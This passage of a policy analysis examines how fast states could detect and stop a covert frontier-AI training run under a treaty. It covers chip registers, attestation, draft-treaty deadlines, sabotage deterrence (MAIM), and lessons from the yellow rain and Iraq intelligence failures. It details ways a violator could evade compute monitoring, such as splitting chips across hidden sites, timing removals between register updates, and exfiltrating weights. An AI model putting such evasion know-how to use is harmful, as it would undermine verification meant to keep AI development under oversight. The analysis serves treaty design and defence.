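| 6 | 12.89 | Never begins | About 9 |

The required catch-up times are based on the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost lowers each of them by about 3.4 months. For a two-month delay at the original cost, the same method gives month 11.0, close to the paper's 10.9.

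Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. The catch-up time never exceeds 12 months, so a delay of more than 12 − 6.89 = 5.1 months rules the agreement out from the start. A delay of 89 days, as in the Iran deal between a refused inspection and restored sanctions, would end the agreement around month 7.

This comparison may be too pessimistic, because a government can restart its own AI program without asking the Security Council. But in Gan's model, findings are public and always true. Real governments would start with an ambiguous signal, and the time they spent confirming it and agreeing on what it meant would have to count toward either D or ℓ.

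### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the values and monitoring costs as illustrative inputs, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the follower's catch-up time must fall as long as computing power grows and the AI systems stay frozen.

The speed of the decline depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every three months instead of six, the last supportable month would be 10.9 instead of 18.9. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, which suggests slower growth than Gan assumes and a later date. Epoch also found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That roughly matches Gan's six-month lag, though the comparison covers only published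 models in one field.

Gan and the AI Futures Project draw opposite conclusions from growing computing power because they consider different violations. In Gan's scenario, the follower secretly resumes its normal national program, so every new chip in the country helps it catch up. In Plan A, the violator has only the chips it hid at the beginning, and they become a smaller share of the total as the monitored data centers grow. Inspectors who can see what the declared chips are doing would probably notice Gan's violation sooner than Plan A's.

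A more equal rivalry leaves less time. A follower that had the leader's computing power but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost, even with no delay. If the two countries began with equal capability, a secret advance would put the violator ahead at once, so an agreement could last only if a small lead was not decisive. If a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, cooperation would be possible until month 12.4.

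The model also assumes that the leader loses once it is overtaken. In the main calibration, however, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The assumption therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for military or political gain before the leader recovered.

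Finally, the leader has to be willing to restart. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in the underlying scenario an immediate race carries an 80% risk. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so the threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the original monitoring cost and no delay, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

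## Which stages could be compressed for a covert training run?

In the example of the 16,000 hidden chips, the run takes 181 days and another state detects it on day 60. That leaves 121 days for all five stages and for carrying out the decision. No arms control dispute described so far went from detection to an effective response that quickly. But much of the delay came from questions that governments could have settled before any violation, such as what counts as a violation, how soon inspectors may enter, and what happens if a council cannot agree.

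The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has tried to settle such questions in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the example. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

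### Confirming the intelligence

A treaty can make any undeclared cluster above a set size a violation in itself, as Syria's undeclared reactor was. Analysts then have to show only that the chips exist and that nobody declared them, without having to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

The draft treaty lets parties keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move all larger clusters into declared sites and give the technical body a register of the chips. The party would have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, so a state that moved chips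 to a hidden site would break the treaty before training began.

However, if a state removed chips the day after the register was updated, the loss might not show up until the next update 90 days later, half the length of the 181-day run. Small clusters are also easy to hide, since three servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit and would fit in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

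At declared sites, parties could rely on attestation, in which a chip or hardware beside it produces tamper-resistant evidence of where the chip is or what it has computed. Daley argues that attestation has to continue during training, because a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how this could work without handing over secrets. As the chips run, hardware in the data center produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The operator later releases the data inside a neutral data center that both sides have built and checked. Software there compares the data with the commitments, tests whether the work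 followed the rules, and reports only the result.

Security features already in some chips could produce such commitments, as could new devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design that uses passive optical splitters to copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

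Installing a full verification system would take much longer. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect new mechanisms inside chips to take several years, and devices outside the chips perhaps only several months. Until such a system is in place, states would depend on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could start immediately, though inspectors need access to the sites.

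With continuous monitoring, confirming a violation at a declared site might take days. A missing record or a broken seal would be a reason to act even if nobody yet knew what the chips had done. At a hidden site, analysts would still need evidence from inside the building, as they did at al-Kibar. The size rule would shorten their work only after they had found the site.

### Reaching agreement inside the government

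A clear rule also gives ministries less to argue about. Before the United States could accuse Russia over the 9M729, officials had to estimate how far the missile could fly, which is harder than counting chips. The draft treaty also avoids disputes about motive, because it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

Officials would still have to decide how sure they need to be. Harack and colleagues treat this as a political choice, in which negotiators can weigh certainty against cost, delay and the risk to secrets. A government could make that choice before a crisis, for example by deciding that a "very likely" violation is enough to demand access but that only an "almost certain" one justifies sanctions.

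It could prepare its responses as well. Daley wants the parties to agree on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Ministries could then pick a response from a list, so a small breach would not force them to choose between a major confrontation and doing nothing. He gives no time limits for any of these steps.

Advance agreement would probably cut this stage to about six weeks, as in the New START finding on the canceled commission session. To go much faster, leaders would have to treat the case as an emergency. They might hesitate for reasons that no treaty text can remove, such as an upcoming summit or trade negotiation.

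### Consulting allies

Governments agree faster if they have been looking at the same data. Under the draft treaty, the technical body passes everything it receives to both the United States and China, so both would already have the same registers, monitoring records and inspection results when a dispute began.

America's allies would get less information, because the Council may invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive material but does not have to. France or Japan could therefore end up relying on American conclusions, much as France did before the invasion of Ukraine. A standing group of analysts from many countries, with access to the same records, would let allies form their own views without waiting for Washington's.

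Shared monitoring helps least with a hidden site, because the evidence comes mainly from satellites, intercepted messages and informants. The draft gives the technical body a division to receive such intelligence and requires it to protect secrets. But the same article bars the body from withholding any information from the United States or China. So an American report about a hidden Chinese cluster would apparently go straight to Beijing. The United States would probably keep its best evidence to itself, and the disclosure dilemma would return.

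Consulting allies could take only days, as the public stage of the Fordow case did after months of joint preparation. For an AI treaty, allies would need to do equivalent preparation before they had a suspect.

### Confronting the violator

The draft treaty is most specific about what the accused must do.

| Step in the draft treaty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused acknowledges the concern | 36 hours |
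| The accused explains itself | 5 days |
| The Council decides whether to inspect | None |
| The accused lets inspectors in | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| The Council decides whether there was a violation | None |
| The Council decides on a response | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues halved this to five because AI moves quickly, and they suggest that even five days may be too long.

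If a treaty sets a fixed deadline for access, refusing access past that deadline is a breach, whatever the site contains. An AI treaty should define any exceptions narrowly, or the accused will spend the time arguing that one applies, as Russia did over the New START inspections.

The accused could still use 24 hours to remove evidence. The draft lets other parties watch the site during that time and inspect people and vehicles that leave. This could catch someone carrying a hard drive, but a two-terabyte model can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Network monitoring is meant to prevent such transfers at declared sites. If it kept the weights from leaving the site, stopping a run late could still deprive the violator of the model.

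Someone also has to start the process, and AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, points out that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. It proposes letting anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, including letting inspectors obtain a search warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. It sets no deadline for acting on what inspectors find.

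### Acting through institutions

The deadlines missing from the draft all concern the Council, whose voting rule makes their absence more serious. Council members must agree unanimously to order an inspection, find a violation or call for sanctions, so China could block all three if the United States accused it.

Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default, so no inspection takes place until both powers approve it. In the commentary, they hope the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. That hope seems misplaced if the accused can prevent a ruling.

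The draft requires chips to be switched off if the technical body decides that it cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work, and inspectors must check that they stay off. This could stop a suspicious run before anyone proves a violation. But any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the owner of the chips might be able to keep them running.

The parties could get around this by extending another clause, which lets the head of the technical body tighten the treaty's limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. The parties could give the same official power to order a 30-day shutdown and exclude the accused from any vote to cancel it. The shutdown would then start without a Council vote, and the Council would have 30 days to debate it.

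Licensing would go further by requiring a decision before a run starts. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, training hardware stays locked until a jointly checked facility has examined the training plan and issued a license. If the license also expired every week, other parties could stop a run by declining to renew it, without sanctions or a new vote. Scher and colleagues discuss chips that need regular approval from several countries, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. They leave both out of their draft, which they say sticks to minimal deterrence.

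The Oxford report does not cover most kinds of enforcement, including sanctions and war, but it explains why speed matters for deterrence. In a repeated game, players cooperate more readily if cheating brings a quick response, because the cheater has less time to benefit. Even impatient governments might keep an agreement if they expected a quick response to cheating.

### Fitting the stages into 121 days

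The next table is illustrative. Each number comes from a case, a treaty or an estimate discussed earlier, but no government has completed every stage at the fast speed in a single response. The response to the 9M729 took at least 92 months, far longer than the slow estimates. The last column shows the total time if one stage is slow and all the others are fast.

| Stage | Slow (days) | Source of the slow estimate | Fast (days) | Source of the fast estimate | Total if only this stage is slow (days) |
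|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the intelligence | 90 | Heinonen's estimate for a concealed Iranian dash | 14 | His upper limit for noticing an open dash | 174 |
| Reaching agreement inside the government | 150 | The New START finding on inspections | 42 | The New START finding on the commission | 206 |
| Consulting allies | 60 | The warnings about Ukraine | 4 | The public stage of the Fordow case | 154 |
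| Confronting the violator | 168 | Access to the Kalaye workshop | 5 | The chemical weapons deadline for access | 261 |
| Acting through institutions | 82 | UN sanctions after North Korea's fifth test | 30 | Snapback in 2025 | 150 |
| Carrying out the decision | 21 | FPRI's "few weeks" for air strikes on Iran | 3 | Crisis Group's "matter of days" for the same | 116 |
| **Total** | **571** | | **98** | | |

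At the slow pace, the response would arrive more than a year after the run had finished. At the fast pace, it would take 98 days and arrive 23 days before the run finished. The state could then detect the run as late as day 83 and still stop it.

If any one of the five stages stays slow, the total exceeds 121 days. A treaty with excellent monitoring and 24-hour inspections would fail if its council took 82 days to decide, as the Security Council did in 2016. Consulting allies at the pace of the Ukraine warnings would make the response 33 days late, even though that stage looks the least troublesome in the fast column.

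Once the other stages are short, agreement inside the government takes the most time, at 42 of the 98 days, followed by the 30-day snapback period. Neither depends on laboratories or satellites. Negotiators chose 30 days for the Iran deal, but they could choose five days for an AI treaty, the time the Security Council took to impose sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test. That would cut the total to 73 days, with agreement inside the government taking more than half.

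Some of the fast estimates are optimistic. Heinonen's two-week estimate applied to declared plants that inspectors already visited, and a hidden cluster could take much longer to confirm. No state has tested the chemical weapons deadline. The three-day estimate for carrying out the decision assumes air strikes, which would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state than against Iran. If the accused cooperated, switching off the chips might take only hours.

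The fast response would also come too late for any cluster of more than about 29,500 chips, even if detection were immediate. At the chip speed assumed throughout, such a cluster passes 10^26 FLOP in under 98 days. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the response would be too late for any cluster of more than about 295 chips. The 16,000 chips in the example would pass that limit in less than two days.

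For large clusters and low limits, the response has to start before training does. If a state spends eight months building a hidden site and then trains for 29 days, another state that notices the construction after four months and responds in 98 days will finish more than three weeks before training is due to begin. But the responding state needs a violation to respond to. Under the draft's rule on chip transfers, the violation would occur when the chips moved, which might be only shortly before the run. A duty to declare planned sites, like the IAEA rule at issue over Fordow, would make the hidden site a violation much earlier.

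### What monitoring would reveal

States may refuse the monitoring that a fast response requires. As Daley explains, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows whether a state is complying can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where outsiders cannot learn enough without the state's cooperation and where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place.

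The same chips in a large data center may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a military program. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can bring computing power online, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Daley adds that a rival could store harmless-looking records and analyze them years later with better AI.

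He describes a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite those doubts to demand more access. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder. Short deadlines could add to the problem, because a state with 24 hours to admit inspectors has little time to hide legitimate secrets.

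Secrecy can also add delay directly. Harack and colleagues note that a monitored state will generally prefer a longer gap between an activity and the check on it, while the other side wants a shorter one. If the parties agreed to hold back monitoring data for 60 days, about a third of the 181-day run would pass before anyone could examine the first day's records.

Technology is a partial answer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety questions. Both sides used attestation to approve the code before the model's weights and the questions entered a secure part of Google's system. Google did not see the questions, and the testers did not see the weights.

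The pilot shows that two organizations can run a joint test without exposing their secrets to each other. But it involved a willing company and a finished model, while verifying a treaty would mean checking months of training by a state that might be trying to cheat. Daley wants the designers of any such system to measure what it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. He considers it conjecture that such monitoring could keep secrets safe from a hostile state.

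Coe and Vaynman's objection is weaker against counting chips than against checking what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector walking through a data center would see little beyond the building's layout, the equipment and its connections, which are what the inspector came to check. They regard the missile sites covered by the INF Treaty as much more sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed to inspections there.

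Military clusters remain difficult because their locations may be secret. The draft treaty allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites but still requires states to declare them. Armed forces that kept a cluster secret for ordinary military reasons would breach the treaty even if they had trained nothing forbidden. Governments might insist on exempting such sites, but an exempt cluster would be an ideal place for a covert training run.

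### Chips that nobody monitors

Attestation and chip registers produce evidence only about chips that someone has declared or traced. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge in verifying a halt to AI research. Perhaps a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for worldwide, and the 16,000 in the example would be less than 2% of them.

A site with 16,000 chips is within the range that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find, though nobody has tested this against a state trying to hide one. The violator could instead split the chips among 16 sites with 1,000 each. That may slow training, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train across distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

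Finding one of those sites would barely delay the run. Suppose a state detects it on day 60 and shuts it down 98 days later, on day 158. The run continues on the other 15 sites at 15/16 of its original speed, so the last 23 days of work take about 24.5 days, a delay of about a day and a half. To stop the run, inspectors would have to find most of the sites at about the same time, and the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

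For hidden projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A whistleblower could shorten confirmation by weeks, because someone who works at a secret site may know what it computes and where the other sites are. Governments could quickly set up secure channels and offer asylum and rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a person in a closed military program faces much greater danger than an employee reporting fraud, so the comparison may make whistleblowing look more promising than it is.

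A compressed procedure would still limit what a violator could do with hidden chips. The violator would have to avoid the largest sites, accept slower training and keep more people quiet.

### Binding a government in advance

Governments may want fast, automatic rules for their rivals but not for themselves. The draft treaty allows for this reluctance. It sets strict deadlines for states to answer questions or grant access, but gives the United States and China a veto over every decision with serious consequences. Even so, according to the proposal, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence as of mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

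Refusing to accept automatic penalties can be reasonable. A leader who accepts them can no longer weigh the circumstances, and a mistaken alarm could shut down data centers that hospitals or banks rely on. A country that expects to lead in AI would also have more to lose from an automatic shutdown than one that expects to follow.

Negotiators could ask for narrower commitments. A 30-day pause at one site is easier to accept than permanent sanctions, and it would outlast a run that needed only 29 days. The treaty could let the owner keep using the chips for work that inspectors had already approved. It could also end the pause automatically unless the accuser produced more evidence, so a government that agreed in advance would know the most it could lose from a mistake.

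Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly if they found the political will. The joint tests of monitoring methods that Daley proposes could begin as unofficial exercises, and they could cover how governments make decisions as well as how sensors perform. A government could give its ministries evidence of an invented violation and time how long they take to agree on a finding. The result would be a better estimate of that delay than the six weeks borrowed from New START.

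## Can states act before the process is complete, and what if they are wrong?

Even the compressed procedure takes 98 days, while a cluster of 100,000 chips can pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A government that detects such a run has to act on incomplete evidence or accept that its response will come too late. How much evidence it needs depends largely on whether it could undo the action if the suspicion proved wrong.

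### Pausing, restarting and attacking

Precautionary steps are the easiest to undo. Suppliers can hold back chips the suspected state has ordered, or the operator of a suspected site can stop work until inspectors arrive.

Withholding chips can keep a run from speeding up, though it doesn't slow a run that already has all the chips it needs. If the violator with 16,000 hidden chips diverted another 16,000 from a delivery on day 90, the run would finish on about day 136 instead of day 181, so blocking the delivery would give states 45 more days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for chip transfers between parties, so negotiators would have to let the technical body suspend that presumption while it investigates.

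The operator can pause a site by disconnecting its main and backup power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that outsiders could check this from the site's power draw or perhaps from thermal images. Cutting the power would also stop any ordinary computing in the building, so the operator might instead unplug only the AI chips, on camera. A pause has to come early. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as fairly straightforward in data centers but much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers.

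Expiring chip licenses could also enforce a pause. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut the chips down. A chip with a fresh license could therefore keep training for days after an order to stop. Reversing the pause would require new licenses. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys used to issue them, the chips would be permanently useless, so the paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

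A rival can also resume its own AI development, which is the response in Gan's model. It can halt again if the alarm proves false, but it keeps whatever it has learned. By then the other side may have restarted too, and both countries could end up racing even though each would have preferred to keep the agreement.

Sabotage and attack are the hardest actions to undo, though some forms are easier to undo than others. Corrupting a training run may set the developer back only a few days, because training can resume from a saved version. A missile strike destroys equipment, may kill people and invites retaliation.

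### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known proposal for acting early, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might endanger them all. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable such a project before it succeeds. If every government expects its rivals to do so, each should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence first.

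The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which the fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how that fear works with a simple model. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the gain if it does, R the damage from retaliation if it does not, and K the fixed cost of acting. The strike pays only if

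V > (K + (1 − π)R) ÷ π.

If π is 50% and K is 1, raising R from 100 to 1,000 raises the gain needed from 102 to 1,002. According to the paper, the threat of retaliation does not protect a state that waits in an AI race, because the winner would be too powerful to retaliate against. Under MAIM, rivals therefore have to act before the project succeeds.

Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and coauthors, states would start with covert sabotage and move on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down. The paper also recommends that rivals build data centers far from cities and tell each other what would provoke an attack.

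Under MAIM, a state can act without consulting its allies or waiting for an institution to decide. It also needs no finding of a violation, because it only has to believe that a rival's project threatens it. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), MAIM in its minimal form needs no new treaty. The state does not have to confront its rival, since mild sabotage can serve as the warning.

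If a state skips the stages involving allies, confrontation and institutions, the earlier estimate for a fast response falls from 98 days to 59, and the estimate for a slow one falls from 571 to 261. The slow response would still miss the 121-day deadline by 140 days, because officials still have to confirm the intelligence and agree to act on it. They might argue longer over sabotage than over a diplomatic protest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect much of the preparation to be finished by then, since intelligence and military agencies routinely spy on rival AI projects and plan cyberattacks on data centers.

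### What a rival can observe

MAIM depends on each country knowing how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that countries can know this. Chips and data centers are a poor guide to progress, as American officials discovered in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Progress may come in bursts too sudden for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. And the spying that MAIM requires would also help each side steal the other's methods, so it could cause a crisis.

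Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new algorithm and respond too late. Both governments would know such mistakes were possible, so each might attack first for fear that the other was about to.

His point about chips is weaker under a treaty that bans undeclared clusters, because inspectors can then count chips without having to judge progress toward superintelligence.

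MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, finds a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. Abecassis replies that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack.

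He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. He would rather set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers, which other states can observe more easily. MIRI's draft treaty followed that approach seven months later.

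Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would attack even without it, and that agreed signals would at least give those states something to do before attacking. They cite projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

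This answer makes a strong case about the danger of doing nothing, but it does not solve Arnold's problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, a state can use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. But an innocent state would not know what it was supposed to stop, and might conclude that its rival attacks on bad evidence.

Later critics have focused on whether governments would carry out the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He proposes that both promise not to attack and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure. These measures would make a first strike less tempting, but dispersal and concealment conflict with a treaty that concentrates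 chips so inspectors can count them. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly because that makes them easier to disable.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless computing. They say policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves at great speed. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2025) draws a similar lesson from a RAND study, writing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Teaching leaders about the danger could therefore make them more willing to enforce a treaty but also more likely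 to attack by mistake.

### The yellow rain charge

On 13 September 1981, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia. If true, the charge implied breaches of the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Refugees had described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and caused bleeding, blisters and death. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that the symptoms fitted no known chemical weapon. Sharon Watson, a military toxicologist, suggested fungal toxins only in July 1981. Two months later, Haig said that laboratory analysis of physical evidence had found them. That evidence was a leaf and a stem, according to Pringle in *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*.

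| Date | Event | Months from the charge |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | Refugees give American officials leaves with yellow spots | −27 |
| December 1980 | The UN General Assembly approves an expert investigation | −9 |
| July 1981 | Watson suggests fungal toxins | −2 |
| September 1981 | Haig makes the charge | 0 |
| January 1982 | A British government scientist finds that a sample is mostly pollen | 4 |
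| November 1982 | American officials disclose the pollen and call it part of the weapon | 14 |
| March 1984 | Scientists in Thailand see bees produce a yellow shower | 30 |

Meselson and Robinson (2008) explain in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that the yellow spots were the feces of wild honeybees. The bees leave their nests in great numbers, fly too high for people to see them easily, and can cover an acre with spots in minutes. Laboratories examined at least 100 yellow samples, and all consisted mainly of pollen. An American government team saw such showers in April 1984.

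Investigators had skipped some simple checks. They had samples for more than two years before anyone identified the main ingredient under a microscope. They questioned witnesses using unreliable methods, and no one independently reviewed the assessment. Distillations, a history of science magazine, also reports that toxin levels were not significantly higher in the leaves with yellow spots than in other plants in the region.

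The UN investigation was still incomplete, and entomologists did not yet know whether tropical Asian bees defecated in swarms. But Chinese scientists had already investigated yellow showers in Jiangsu Province in 1976, where villagers had also suspected poison from aircraft. The scientists traced the showers to bees and published their findings in 1977.

When the pollen became known, officials fitted it into their theory. Watson said that it helped carry the toxins into the lungs and called the mixture "very clever". Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that no two spots had the same mix of pollen, even on a single leaf, which would be very unlikely with a manufactured weapon.

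Meselson led much of the criticism and took part in the fieldwork in Thailand, so his account is not neutral. Tucker treated the controversy as unresolved and cited defectors and leaked intelligence that linked Soviet advisers to chemical weapons. Still, government laboratories in six countries could not tell the yellow samples from bee feces. This removes the main physical evidence and makes the witnesses' accounts less credible, though it does not rule out every other alleged attack. An accusation should be easy to withdraw, but the United States had not withdrawn this one when Tucker wrote twenty years later.

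### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

On 1 October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They finished it in about three weeks, far faster than usual, because senators wanted it before Congress voted on the use of force.

The agencies overruled their own specialists on one important point. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate recorded their dissent but adopted the CIA's view.

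Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The CIA had not yet questioned him when Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made the story up. In October 2002, American officials obtained copies of documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA received them in February 2003 and established within a few weeks that they were forgeries.

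The most useful check, inspection by the UN, was still under way. Inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began 13 days later.

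The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program and destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. American suspicions had some basis, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range. But the inspectors had found those missiles and were supervising their destruction when the war interrupted them.

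### How confident should a government be?

Let c be the probability that a suspected violation is real, H the harm of acting against an innocent state, and W the harm of waiting if the state is guilty. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)H, and waiting has one of cW. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − c)H < cW, or c > H ÷ (H + W).

The confidence a government needs therefore rises with the harm of a mistaken action and falls with the harm of waiting.

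Suppose that letting a forbidden run finish does 50 units of harm, pausing an innocent site for a month does 5, and bombing an innocent site does 500. The units are arbitrary, and we assume for now that both measures always stop a forbidden run without doing any other harm. The table uses the confidence levels from one, two and three positive checks in the earlier example.

| Confidence | Expected cost of a pause | Expected cost of a strike | Expected cost of waiting |
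|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3.40 | 340 | 16.0 |
| 81% | 0.95 | 95 | 40.5 |
| 97% | 0.15 | 15 | 48.5 |

A pause is better than waiting at all three levels because it requires only 9% confidence (5 ÷ 55) that a violation has occurred. A strike requires 91% (500 ÷ 550), so it is better than waiting only in the last row. Even there, a pause has a far lower expected loss, so a strike makes sense only if a pause is impossible or would probably fail.

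A violator may well ignore an order to pause. If only four in ten obey, the expected loss from ordering a pause at 97% confidence rises to 0.15 + 0.97 × 0.6 × 50, or about 29. That is still less than the expected loss from waiting, but about twice the expected loss from a strike.

Including retaliation in the model makes strikes harder to justify. If bombing a guilty state provokes retaliation that does damage R, the confidence required for a strike is H ÷ (H + W − R). With R at 40, the required confidence rises from 91% to 98%. If R is 50 or more, even complete certainty does not justify a strike. This may often be the case between nuclear-armed states, and it supports the doubts of Rendall and colleagues.

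W is the harm of waiting for the next piece of evidence, and it changes during a training run. When months of training remain, waiting another three weeks might do only 2 units of harm. A government would then need 71% confidence to justify a pause and 99.6% to justify a strike. When the run is about to finish, W approaches 50 and these thresholds drop to 9% and 91%. A government could therefore reasonably hold back at 32% confidence early in a run and order a pause at the same confidence near its end.

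In Iraq, H was the harm a war would do. W was small because inspectors were in the country and wanted only a few more months. The rule therefore required the United States to be almost certain, but its own agencies disagreed about the nuclear evidence. The rule also requires officials to be confident about the claim that would justify acting. At al-Kibar, the agencies were sure there was a reactor but not that there was a weapons program.

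### Testing a graduated response

In a graduated response, a government starts with a small, reversible step and does more as the evidence improves. The expected benefits of this approach outweigh the expected harms if the early steps gain enough time and do not ruin the agreement.

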